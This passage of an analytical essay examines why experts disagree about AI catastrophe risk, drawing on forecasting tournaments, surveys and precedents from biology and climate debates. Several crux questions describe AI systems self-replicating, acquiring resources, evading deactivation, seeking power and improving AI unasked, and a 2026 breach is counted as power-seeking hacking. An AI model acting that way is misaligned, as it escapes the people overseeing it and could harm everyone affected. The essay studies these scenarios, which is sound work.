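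People who start with different estimates can still disagree after seeing the same evidence, even if they reason perfectly. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a worried colleague puts it at 25 per cent. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, each should multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic goes up to about 1 per cent and the colleague to about 77, which triples the gap between them.

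### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the expert panel mentioned earlier, first tested persuasion on this subject in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who analysed the results with the Institute. One aim, the Institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts.

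*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between AI experts and superforecasters did not materially move either side, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent.

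Some readers thought the tournament was a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant complained that team discussions had dwindled. The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive experiment.

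### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the experiment an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would settle the disagreement. The Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and had defended their forecasts well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

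The project ran from April to May 2023. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and related material on existential risk. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

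Every participant estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people, or a tiny economy, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

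Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. The concerned participants accurately reported the sceptics' arguments that killing everyone is very hard and that many separate things would have to go wrong. Reciting an argument is a modest test of understanding, but the survey responses do rule out the explanation that Alexander had proposed for the tournament.

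Adversarial collaborations in other research have changed more minds, though not dramatically. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together and learned when each side's theory held. The participants in the AI project could not run similar studies, because nobody can yet observe the year 2100.

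The Institute picked people for being far apart, so the size of the gap says nothing about how divided researchers are in general. (The median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 5 per cent, lies between the two groups, although the question was different.)

### Questions that would change someone's mind

Participants also had to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The Institute wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 per cent. This is a good crux for Alice because both answers are reasonably likely and either would move her estimate by several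 points. A question is a poor crux if the answer that would greatly change her estimate is nearly impossible, since she can expect to learn almost nothing from it.

A crux that brings two people together has to do more than move one of them. The calculation for the best one found uses a sceptic whom the study calls Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, who start 22.7 percentage points apart. The question is whether evaluators will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. If the answer is yes, Yael rises to 30.5 per cent, Blake barely moves, and the gap grows to 30.3 points. If it is no, Yael falls to 19.4 per cent and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. Averaging the odds they give to a "yes" produces a chance of about 22 per cent, so the gap they should expect afterwards is

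$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7 \text{ points}.$$

That is one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the reduction is 5.35 per cent.

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the groups made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives some of the best, along with three that would drive the groups further apart. The last column shows the expected change in disagreement for the median pair, with one person from each group.

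| Will this happen by 2030? | Sceptics' median chance | Concerned group's median chance | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 25% | closes 5.4% |
| A robot assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | closes 2.8% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | closes 2.1% |
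| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | closes 2.0% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 10% | closes 1.6% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold in a month | 2% | 15% | closes 1.4% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of six months or more | 3% | 5% | widens 1.5% |
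| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | widens 1.6% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | widens 10.3% |

These percentages can't be added up, because a single event might resolve several questions and nobody forecast the combinations. With only 22 participants, much of the ranking could also be chance. The first row is better supported than the rest, because its question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, while the runner-up was best for seven.

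The last row shows how little the groups trusted each other's authorities. If well-known alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. People assume that someone who reasons as they do must have a good reason for changing their mind, but they don't assume this of people who reason differently, so probably neither group meant that it would simply copy its friends.

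Several popular topics of public debate turned out not to be cruxes. A law requiring tests of AI systems before release, a central part of what Amodei now proposes, would not change either group's median estimate. Neither would American economic growth averaging 4 per cent, or the two American parties coming to differ sharply on whether AI is a top priority. An enforced six-month pause would lower the concerned group's median estimate sharply, to 9 per cent. But participants were mostly imagining a world in which countries had managed to agree on a pause, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the pause alone.

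### What the events of 2026 do to the cruxes

Participants wrote these questions in spring 2023, and AI has since improved faster than either side's experts expected. An AI first won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, whereas in the 2022 tournament superforecasters had predicted 2035 and experts 2030. By 2026 AI was contributing original results in mathematics and, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes, in theoretical physics.

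The participants' own forecasts implied that this should hardly have changed their minds. Sceptics expected to raise their risk estimate from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent if AI solved novel mathematics problems. The concerned group's median estimate would be slightly lower if AI solved them than if it didn't. Both groups already thought AI would probably reach a milestone in coding by 2030. They disagreed much less about how clever AI would become than about whether it would turn against people, so evidence that AI had become cleverer would do little to resolve their disagreement.

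The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is more relevant. Hacking is on the study's list of power-seeking behaviour, and OpenAI paused training afterwards, though it's debatable whether a pause counts as disabling a system. The breach is also relevant to the best crux, but breaking out and hacking one company doesn't show that an agent could sustain itself and resist deactivation. That question requires a conclusion from METR (called ARC Evals in 2023) or a similar evaluator.

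If METR did reach that conclusion, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent, and the median concerned participant's would stay at 25 per cent. They would be 24 points apart, almost as far as when they began. The crux was expected to narrow the gap mainly if several years passed without dangerous abilities appearing, which would have reassured the concerned group. Events like the breach make that outcome less likely. So 2026 may have made sceptics much more worried without bringing the two groups much closer together.

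People are bad at predicting their own changes of mind. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because politicians were taking an interest. When the same group spent about an hour instead of ten minutes on a question about AI killing large numbers of people in two separate incidents, its median estimate of the probability of catastrophe after such incidents fell from 37 per cent to 17. The sceptics might have reacted more strongly to a real breach than to an imagined one. The Institute could find out by asking the same 22 people again.

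### Slow change and burdens of proof

Questions about the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups also differ in their long-term expectations and in more fundamental beliefs. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88 per cent. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays in adopting the technology.

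The groups almost agreed when the period was a thousand years and the list of disasters was widened to include halving the population or making life miserable. The sceptics put the chance of at least one such outcome at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, though it looks like optimism against pessimism.

Sceptics also tended to see extinction as requiring a long series of events that must all happen, while concerned participants tended to see survival that way. With invented numbers, if extinction requires five things to go wrong and each has a 60 per cent chance, the risk is $0.6^5$, or about 8 per cent. If survival requires five things to go right, each with the same chance, the risk of extinction is about 92 per cent. Both calculations are sound, and which one a person uses depends on what they think will happen by default,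 a judgement they make before considering any evidence about AI.

Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out this century. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that humans would live on safely beside something much more intelligent, since many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics also wanted real demonstrations of danger, while concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This is good evidence that the groups differ in where they place the burden of proof. Rosenberg and colleagues mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons why a person favours one approach, but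 they didn't test any of them.

None of this settles how fast AI should be developed. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both were "too damn high".

### Do the unworried simply not know the arguments?

Field (2025) gives a simpler explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent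 that would develop a drive for self-preservation. The clusters correlated with views on how soon to build AGI, if ever. When asked whether we can always turn AI off, respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8.

Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that agents with very different goals will seek similar means, such as resources and their own survival. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests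 that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The rival explanation is that people who already fear AI learn the terms because they read about AI safety, and some make a career of it. Field's figures don't show which explanation is right, and the link is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

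About ten respondents could have produced most of this correlation. They were safety researchers, mainly from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended, and they strongly disagreed that people overstate the risks. Assuming they were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term than the average respondent, they would generate a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

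Field ran a small experiment on how information affects opinions. He gave each respondent one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. The warnings had no clear effect. A few minutes' reading may be too little to change opinions, but the sceptics in the Institute's project had 80 hours and hardly changed theirs either.

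Newcomers may be easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares matched 89 audience members' answers from before and after the hour-long event. The average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

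| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The experts' fall comes from two people and may mean nothing, but the figures above it clearly show that the less people had heard, the more their views moved. This fits the failure of the Institute's project, whose participants had already worked on the subject or taken part in a tournament about it.

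The study supports Field less than it might seem to. Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments were no more worried than people who knew less, and afterwards they were slightly less worried. But everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the audience can't represent experts or the public. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, one of them was the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

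Kestin and Soares also note that career choice could bias surveys of AI researchers towards low estimates of the risk, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason not to build it. If people choose their fields this way, safety researchers would seem more worried, and other AI researchers less worried, than expertise alone would make them. The true effect of expertise could be anything in between. Measuring it would require surveying students before they choose a field and again years later.

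### Forecasts, mechanisms, values and definitions

The Institute's participants made numerical forecasts, whereas most experts argue in words. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points where experts' arguments diverge. They used three language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Two models independently split each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and a third merged the results. Each premise was classed as a fact, a forecast, a claim about what causes what, a value judgement or a definition. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and identified the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the pair settled all the others.

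For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks systems will modify themselves and that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. The table shows the pattern across nearly 7,500 such pairs on existential risk. If people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it, the two columns would match.

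| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% |
| Fact | 39% | 19% |
| Value | 17% | 11% |
| Definition | 5% | 4% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements concern forecasts or mechanisms. Values make up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements are about forecasts, because the guests mainly dispute whether new work will replace the old as it did after earlier inventions. Values and definitions matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people dispute what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of those arguments for the difference to be statistically reliable.

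Koçak and colleagues count forecasts about any date, so their result is compatible with the Institute's finding that forecasts to 2030 explain little. Together, the studies trace the disagreement to beliefs about the longer run and about how AI and societies behave.

The low score for values in arguments about existential risk doesn't show that better forecasts would settle how fast AI should go. People arguing about whether extinction is likely rarely disagree over values, since none of them defends extinction. Arguments about pace involve weighing lives that AI might save against risks to everyone, or freedom to build against public control. When Koçak and colleagues compared Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio on jobs, two of the four root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts.

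The method also has weaknesses. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is reassuring about the extraction, but sorting disagreements by type requires finer judgement. The sample consists of guests one interviewer chose for a programme that leans towards science and technology.

Differing definitions seem to be a minor cause of disagreement among people who debate at length. The Institute's groups worked from the same detailed definition of catastrophe and still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. Loose definitions probably cause more disagreement in public, where "AI risk" can mean extinction by 2100 to one speaker and a bad outcome some time in the next thousand years to another.

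### Employers, money and the loudest voices

Experts' views vary with where they work. In the 2025 interviews with 25 leading researchers, academics were more sceptical than staff at the frontier companies that automated AI research would lead to explosive progress. Field and colleagues found broad agreement that AI would get better first at coding and then at research, but disagreement about what would follow. Sceptics of explosive progress expect diminishing returns to limit how far a system can improve itself.

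Money could explain this, since an employee with shares in an AI company gains if investors believe that explosive progress is near. Access to unreleased models could also explain it, as could the tendency of people who expect the most from AI to join the companies building it. The sample can't distinguish between these explanations. The team invited 182 people, and those who took part included 11 current or former frontier researchers and nine academics. The difference in information may grow, because 17 of the 25 participants expected the most capable coding and research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments.

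The Institute's project suggests that large disagreements can arise without money from AI companies. Most of its sceptics were generalist forecasters, whose careers don't obviously depend on AI, yet they gave the lowest estimates of all. Social pressure is harder to rule out, because many concerned participants came from one community and through one funder. The camps accuse each other of self-interest, and some of the financial interests are on record, but the claim that self-interest explains what experts believe is still conjecture.

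The same is true of the idea that the media push experts apart by giving most attention to the most extreme. It's plausible, because a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent and would like slightly slower progress is a less interesting guest than someone with extreme views. Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger, like those in the *Terminator* films, put researchers off the serious literature, but he didn't measure anyone's exposure to them. Media attention could also make experts look more divided than they are without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers could check this fairly easily by comparing the estimates of experts whom journalists quote with those of researchers drawn at random from the same field.

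## How other sciences have divided over restraint

Scientists in other fields have also argued about whether to slow down risky work, and in some cases they later learned how large the risk had been. Five of these disputes are worth comparing with the one over AI: recombinant DNA, genetically modified (GM) food, climate change, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and mirror life.

### Recombinant DNA

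Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Scientists knew that the virus could turn human cells cancerous in the laboratory. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the course's teacher insisted that the experiment stop immediately. Mertz gave it up. Her supervisor, Paul Berg, at first saw no real danger but called off the work in early 1972.

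Two years later Berg led a small group that met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to decide what the whole field should do. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that some members thought a moratorium would infringe on scientists' right to design their own research. The group still agreed that everyone should put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used animal viruses. They could not agree about inserting random fragments of animal DNA into bacteria, because this covered many experiments with very different risks.

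They published their request in July 1974, and researchers complied. One supplier shipped its enzymes with a notice forbidding customers to use them for the listed experiments. Support was especially strong in Britain, where a technician at a London laboratory had caught smallpox the year before and two people had died. The accident seems to have affected opinion much as the Hugging Face breach did in 2026.

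In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers met at Asilomar to decide what should follow the moratorium. Some biologists didn't want to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium might become permanent. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate changed direction when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the safeguards to the grade. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

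The organisers were wary of holding votes they might lose, but Brenner forced them to. The participants voted to let most research go ahead with safeguards and to defer the most dangerous experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, list the deferred experiments as those with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, those with toxin genes, and those with more than ten litres of culture if the product might be harmful. They admit that their own ignorance was the reason for caution, and recommend that the standards be strictest at the beginning and change as people learn more.

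These votes are the only measure of how far the biologists disagreed, and they are a poor one because the organisers chose the voters. The meeting covered how to do the research safely, but not whether anyone should do it. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a member of the radical group Science for the People, but he couldn't come, and they turned down the younger member he suggested instead.

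The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, then had to turn the recommendations into rules. Its first draft was so lax that 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened it. The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976, when, according to Peterson, recombinant DNA experiments resumed. The pause had lasted nearly two years, about four times the minimum requested in the 2023 letter on AI.

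Within a few years the NIH relaxed the rules. Peterson attributes this to workshops in 1977 and 1978, where scientists reviewed the experiments and generally concluded that the feared "super pathogens" would not appear. Greenbaum (2026), in *Scientific slop*, attributes it to mounting competition. Both explanations have support. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi adds that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the safety rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. Commercial pressure gave people a reason to want looser rules, but the NIH would have found it much harder to justify them without the reassuring results.

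Both sides of the AI debate can learn from this case. An accelerationist can point out that the fears were exaggerated, as *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) concludes, and that the technology went on to produce human insulin and vaccines. Delaying such products by two years does harm. Berg himself said in 2007 that the scientists had "overestimated the risks", according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, but he still thought they had been right to be prudent, because they had no data. In 2015 he recalled that most committee members had privately believed there was little or no risk, though none could say it was zero. So they stopped because they could not rule out the danger, which is a weaker reason than most supporters of an AI pause give.

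That pause was also easier to arrange than one on AI. The letter listed specific experiments, several signers would otherwise have been doing them, and the NIH could enforce the later rules by withholding grants. The 2023 letter covered any AI system more powerful than GPT-4 but gave no way to measure that, and the heads of the leading companies did not sign it.

### GM food and climate change

Recombinant DNA research led to GM crops. In 2014 the Pew Research Center surveyed 2,002 American adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a society covering all the sciences. Pew's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* reports that 88 per cent of the scientists and 37 per cent of the public thought GM food was generally safe to eat. This 51-point gap was the widest on any of the 13 topics where Pew could compare the two groups, and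 wider than the 39-point gap it later found over whether AI would be good for the country.

The 88 per cent includes physicists and engineers who may never have studied food safety. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column by a risk communication consultant, warns that even experts' opinions are mostly secondhand. On GM food, specialists' reviews support the scientists' opinion. In *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?*, Collins cites a US National Academies report that found no persuasive evidence that GM crops harm health or the environment.

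Education explains part of the gap. Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food* (2015) reports that 57 per cent of adults with a postgraduate degree thought GM food safe. So did 48 per cent of adults who knew more about science and 26 per cent of those who knew less. That is better evidence for the deficit model than anything in the AI surveys, but even the postgraduates' figure was 31 points below the scientists'. The public also misjudged what scientists believed, with 67 per cent thinking that scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops.

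Party made no significant difference to views on GM food. KQED's *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take on Food Issues* reports a later Pew survey in which 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats thought GM food was worse for health. Experts and the public can therefore disagree widely on an issue even when the public does not divide by party.

The dispute over GM crops continues, though the rules are changing. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that divides plants made with newer gene-editing techniques into two categories and keeps strict rules for the more complex ones, according to the EU Agri-Food Platform's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques for plants* (2026). The large seed companies had long wanted such a change, while campaign groups call it deregulation by the back door, as AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene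 editing rules* (2026) reports.

Scientists are more worried than the public about climate change. In the 2014 surveys, 87 per cent of AAAS members thought human activity was the main cause of climate change, compared with 50 per cent of the public. Among earth scientists it was 89 per cent, so including other disciplines made little difference. The more famous figure of 97 per cent comes from counting papers. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues examined nearly 12,000 abstracts on global climate change or global warming. About two thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97 per cent of the rest attributed it to people. A similar count for AI would be less useful, because scientists can measure past warming, whereas the main dispute about AI is about systems that nobody has built.

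Public opinion on climate change polarised while scientists agreed. Pew Research Center offered people three answers: the climate is changing mostly because of human activity, mostly because of natural patterns, or there is no solid evidence of warming. Between 2009 and 2014, the share choosing the first answer stayed at about half, while the second fell from 36 to 23 per cent and the third rose from 11 to 25 per cent. If we treat "natural patterns" as the middle answer, the public's polarisation score rose from about 0.46 to 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 that an even spread across the three answers would give. The scientists' score in 2014 was 0.19.

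AI has the opposite pattern, with researchers more divided than the public. On the pace of development, researchers scored 0.73 and the public 0.41. The comparison with climate is loose, because the climate question is about a fact and the AI questions are about preferences or judgements. But it suggests that people are wrong to expect the AI debate to repeat the climate debate, in which united experts face a divided public.

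The parties also differ more over climate change than over GM food. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see solid evidence of warming, and moderate Republicans more likely than conservative ones. Partisans can choose which scientific consensus to defend. *Expert Disagreement* points out that the American March for Science in 2017 championed the consensus on climate change but not the one on GM food, and that most scientists also favoured building more nuclear power plants. People on either side of the AI debate could be just as selective, citing GM food to argue that the public panics or climate change to argue that companies ignore warnings.

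### Dangerous viruses

Some virologists alter viruses in ways that may make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. In 2014 two groups of scientists published rival statements about this work, often called gain-of-function research. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail experiments that could create pandemic viruses until the risks and benefits were thoroughly assessed. Scientists for Science replied that such research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. Like the open letters on AI, these statements showed that there were two camps, but not how many virologists belonged to neither.

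In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process for the riskiest proposals. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, report that a federal advisory board recommended broader oversight in early 2023. Many virologists objected that it would cover too much research whose benefits far outweighed its risks, including vaccine development. Some added that the board lacked expertise in virology. The government asked for comments and published a broader policy in May 2024 that adopted many of the board's recommendations.

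Walsh and Gronvall also interviewed 20 researchers, nearly all of them academic virologists, about the use of AI in their field. Almost none wanted a fixed list of experiments that nobody should run on a computer. They had trouble seeing why AI would make worse pathogens than nature does. Their expertise is useful, but the rules would restrict their own work, and most of the 84 people contacted did not reply. In surveys of AI researchers too, the people who know most about the work often have the most to lose from limits on it.

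A pause in government funding stops only research that depends on that funding. It can work in virology because much of the field relies on public grants. Frontier AI companies have private money, so governments would need another way to enforce a pause.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. Enzymes and immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect or destroy it. It would find fewer usable nutrients, but the scientists who studied the question concluded that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive outside the laboratory.

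They published their warning in the journal *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. There were 38 of them, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that the ability to create one was at least ten years away.

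No survey seems to have measured how widely biologists share the concern about mirror life. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it would be a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*), but that is one well-placed person's impression. Ireland adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. According to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, some of the scientists concerned want a ban or at least heavy restrictions on the research.

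Part of the difficulty is deciding where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they could make useful drugs because the body doesn't break them down easily. The Straits Times article argues for limits on work aimed at mirror organisms, while leaving useful mirror molecules alone. Supporters of the 2025 statement on superintelligence want a similar line between controllable AI tools and superintelligence. That line is harder to draw than the one between a mirror molecule and a mirror bacterium, because the same training run might produce both a better tool for medicine and a step towards superintelligence.

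The mirror life warning is the closest precedent for AI developers' warnings about their own work, and it shows that scientists can come to agree about a danger nobody has observed. But the biologists were giving up a distant goal that earned them no money, while the heads of AI companies would be slowing down their main business.

### Agreement on facts and agreement on policy

Scientists who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to do. In Pew's 2014 survey, 87 per cent of the scientists thought people were changing the climate. When asked about building more nuclear power plants, which emit very little carbon dioxide, 65 per cent were in favour and 33 per cent were not. At least 20 per cent must therefore have thought people were changing the climate and still opposed more nuclear power. Opinions on energy also varied by field, with 53 per cent of engineers favouring more fracking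 (extracting oil and gas by fracturing rock), compared with 25 per cent of biological and medical scientists.

None of this weakens the consensus on the causes of warming, because choosing a remedy also involves costs, other risks and values. *Expert Disagreement* argues that experts' values influence even their factual opinions. People who think a policy has large benefits tend to think its drawbacks are small, though a policy can have both large benefits and large drawbacks. AI researchers seem less prone to this than most, since many of them see a real chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

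The biologists at Asilomar agreed on a policy without agreeing on the facts. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that participants might assess the risks of each line of research differently. The participants could still agree on safeguards because the rules were temporary and varied with the risk. One participant, Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report calling for more data before any of the research went ahead.

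AI experts disagree about both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe still differed more than a hundredfold after eight weeks of argument, so discussing values alone couldn't have settled the matter. But the biologists' example suggests that AI experts could agree on some precautions without first agreeing on a forecast, and most AI researchers already want more safety research.

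The table compares the six cases. "Builders" means the people or companies that do the work in question.

| Case | Evidence base | Gap between experts and public | Commercial stakes | Do the builders warn? | Was restraint achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Very little in 1974; reassuring by 1978 | Public worry lasted longer | Small at first, then growing fast | Yes | Yes, for about two years |
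| GM food | Large reviews find no persuasive evidence of harm | Public more worried | Large | No, seed companies want looser rules | In Europe, though now loosening |
| Climate change | Long records and well-tested theory | Scientists more worried | Very large | The main warnings come from scientists, not fuel producers | Partly, through treaties |
| Dangerous viruses | Disputed estimates of risk and benefit | No comparable poll | Mostly research grants | Some do, others object | Partly, through funding rules |
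| Mirror life | Theory and related experiments | No comparable poll | Small for organisms, larger for molecules | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Frontier AI | Disputed forecasts, some worrying tests and incidents | Public less hopeful and more cautious | Very large | Many do | Short delays by single companies |

Frontier AI is unusual because its builders warn about it even though very large sums of money depend on it. Their warnings are harder to dismiss as uninformed, but restraint is also harder to achieve than in the two biological cases where researchers led the push for restraint.

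Greenbaum proposes that people succeed in restraining a technology only where it has substitutes, where competitors have little to gain by ignoring the restraints, or where regulators can control a single chokepoint. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions. By contrast, recombinant DNA had something like a chokepoint in NIH grants, and mirror molecules can provide many of the benefits of mirror biology without mirror organisms.

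His verdict on AI is convincing for the use of AI tools in genetics, the subject of his article, but less so for training frontier models. Few companies can afford the advanced chips that such training requires, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would rely on monitoring those chips. Governments could therefore limit training by controlling the chips, although they would have to agree to do so, and cheaper training methods would weaken that control. The incentive to abandon restraint remains as strong as he claims.

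### What AI's lack of consensus means

Scientists largely agree about the causes of climate change and the safety of GM food. AI experts have no such agreement about catastrophic risk, and people draw opposite conclusions from this lack of agreement.

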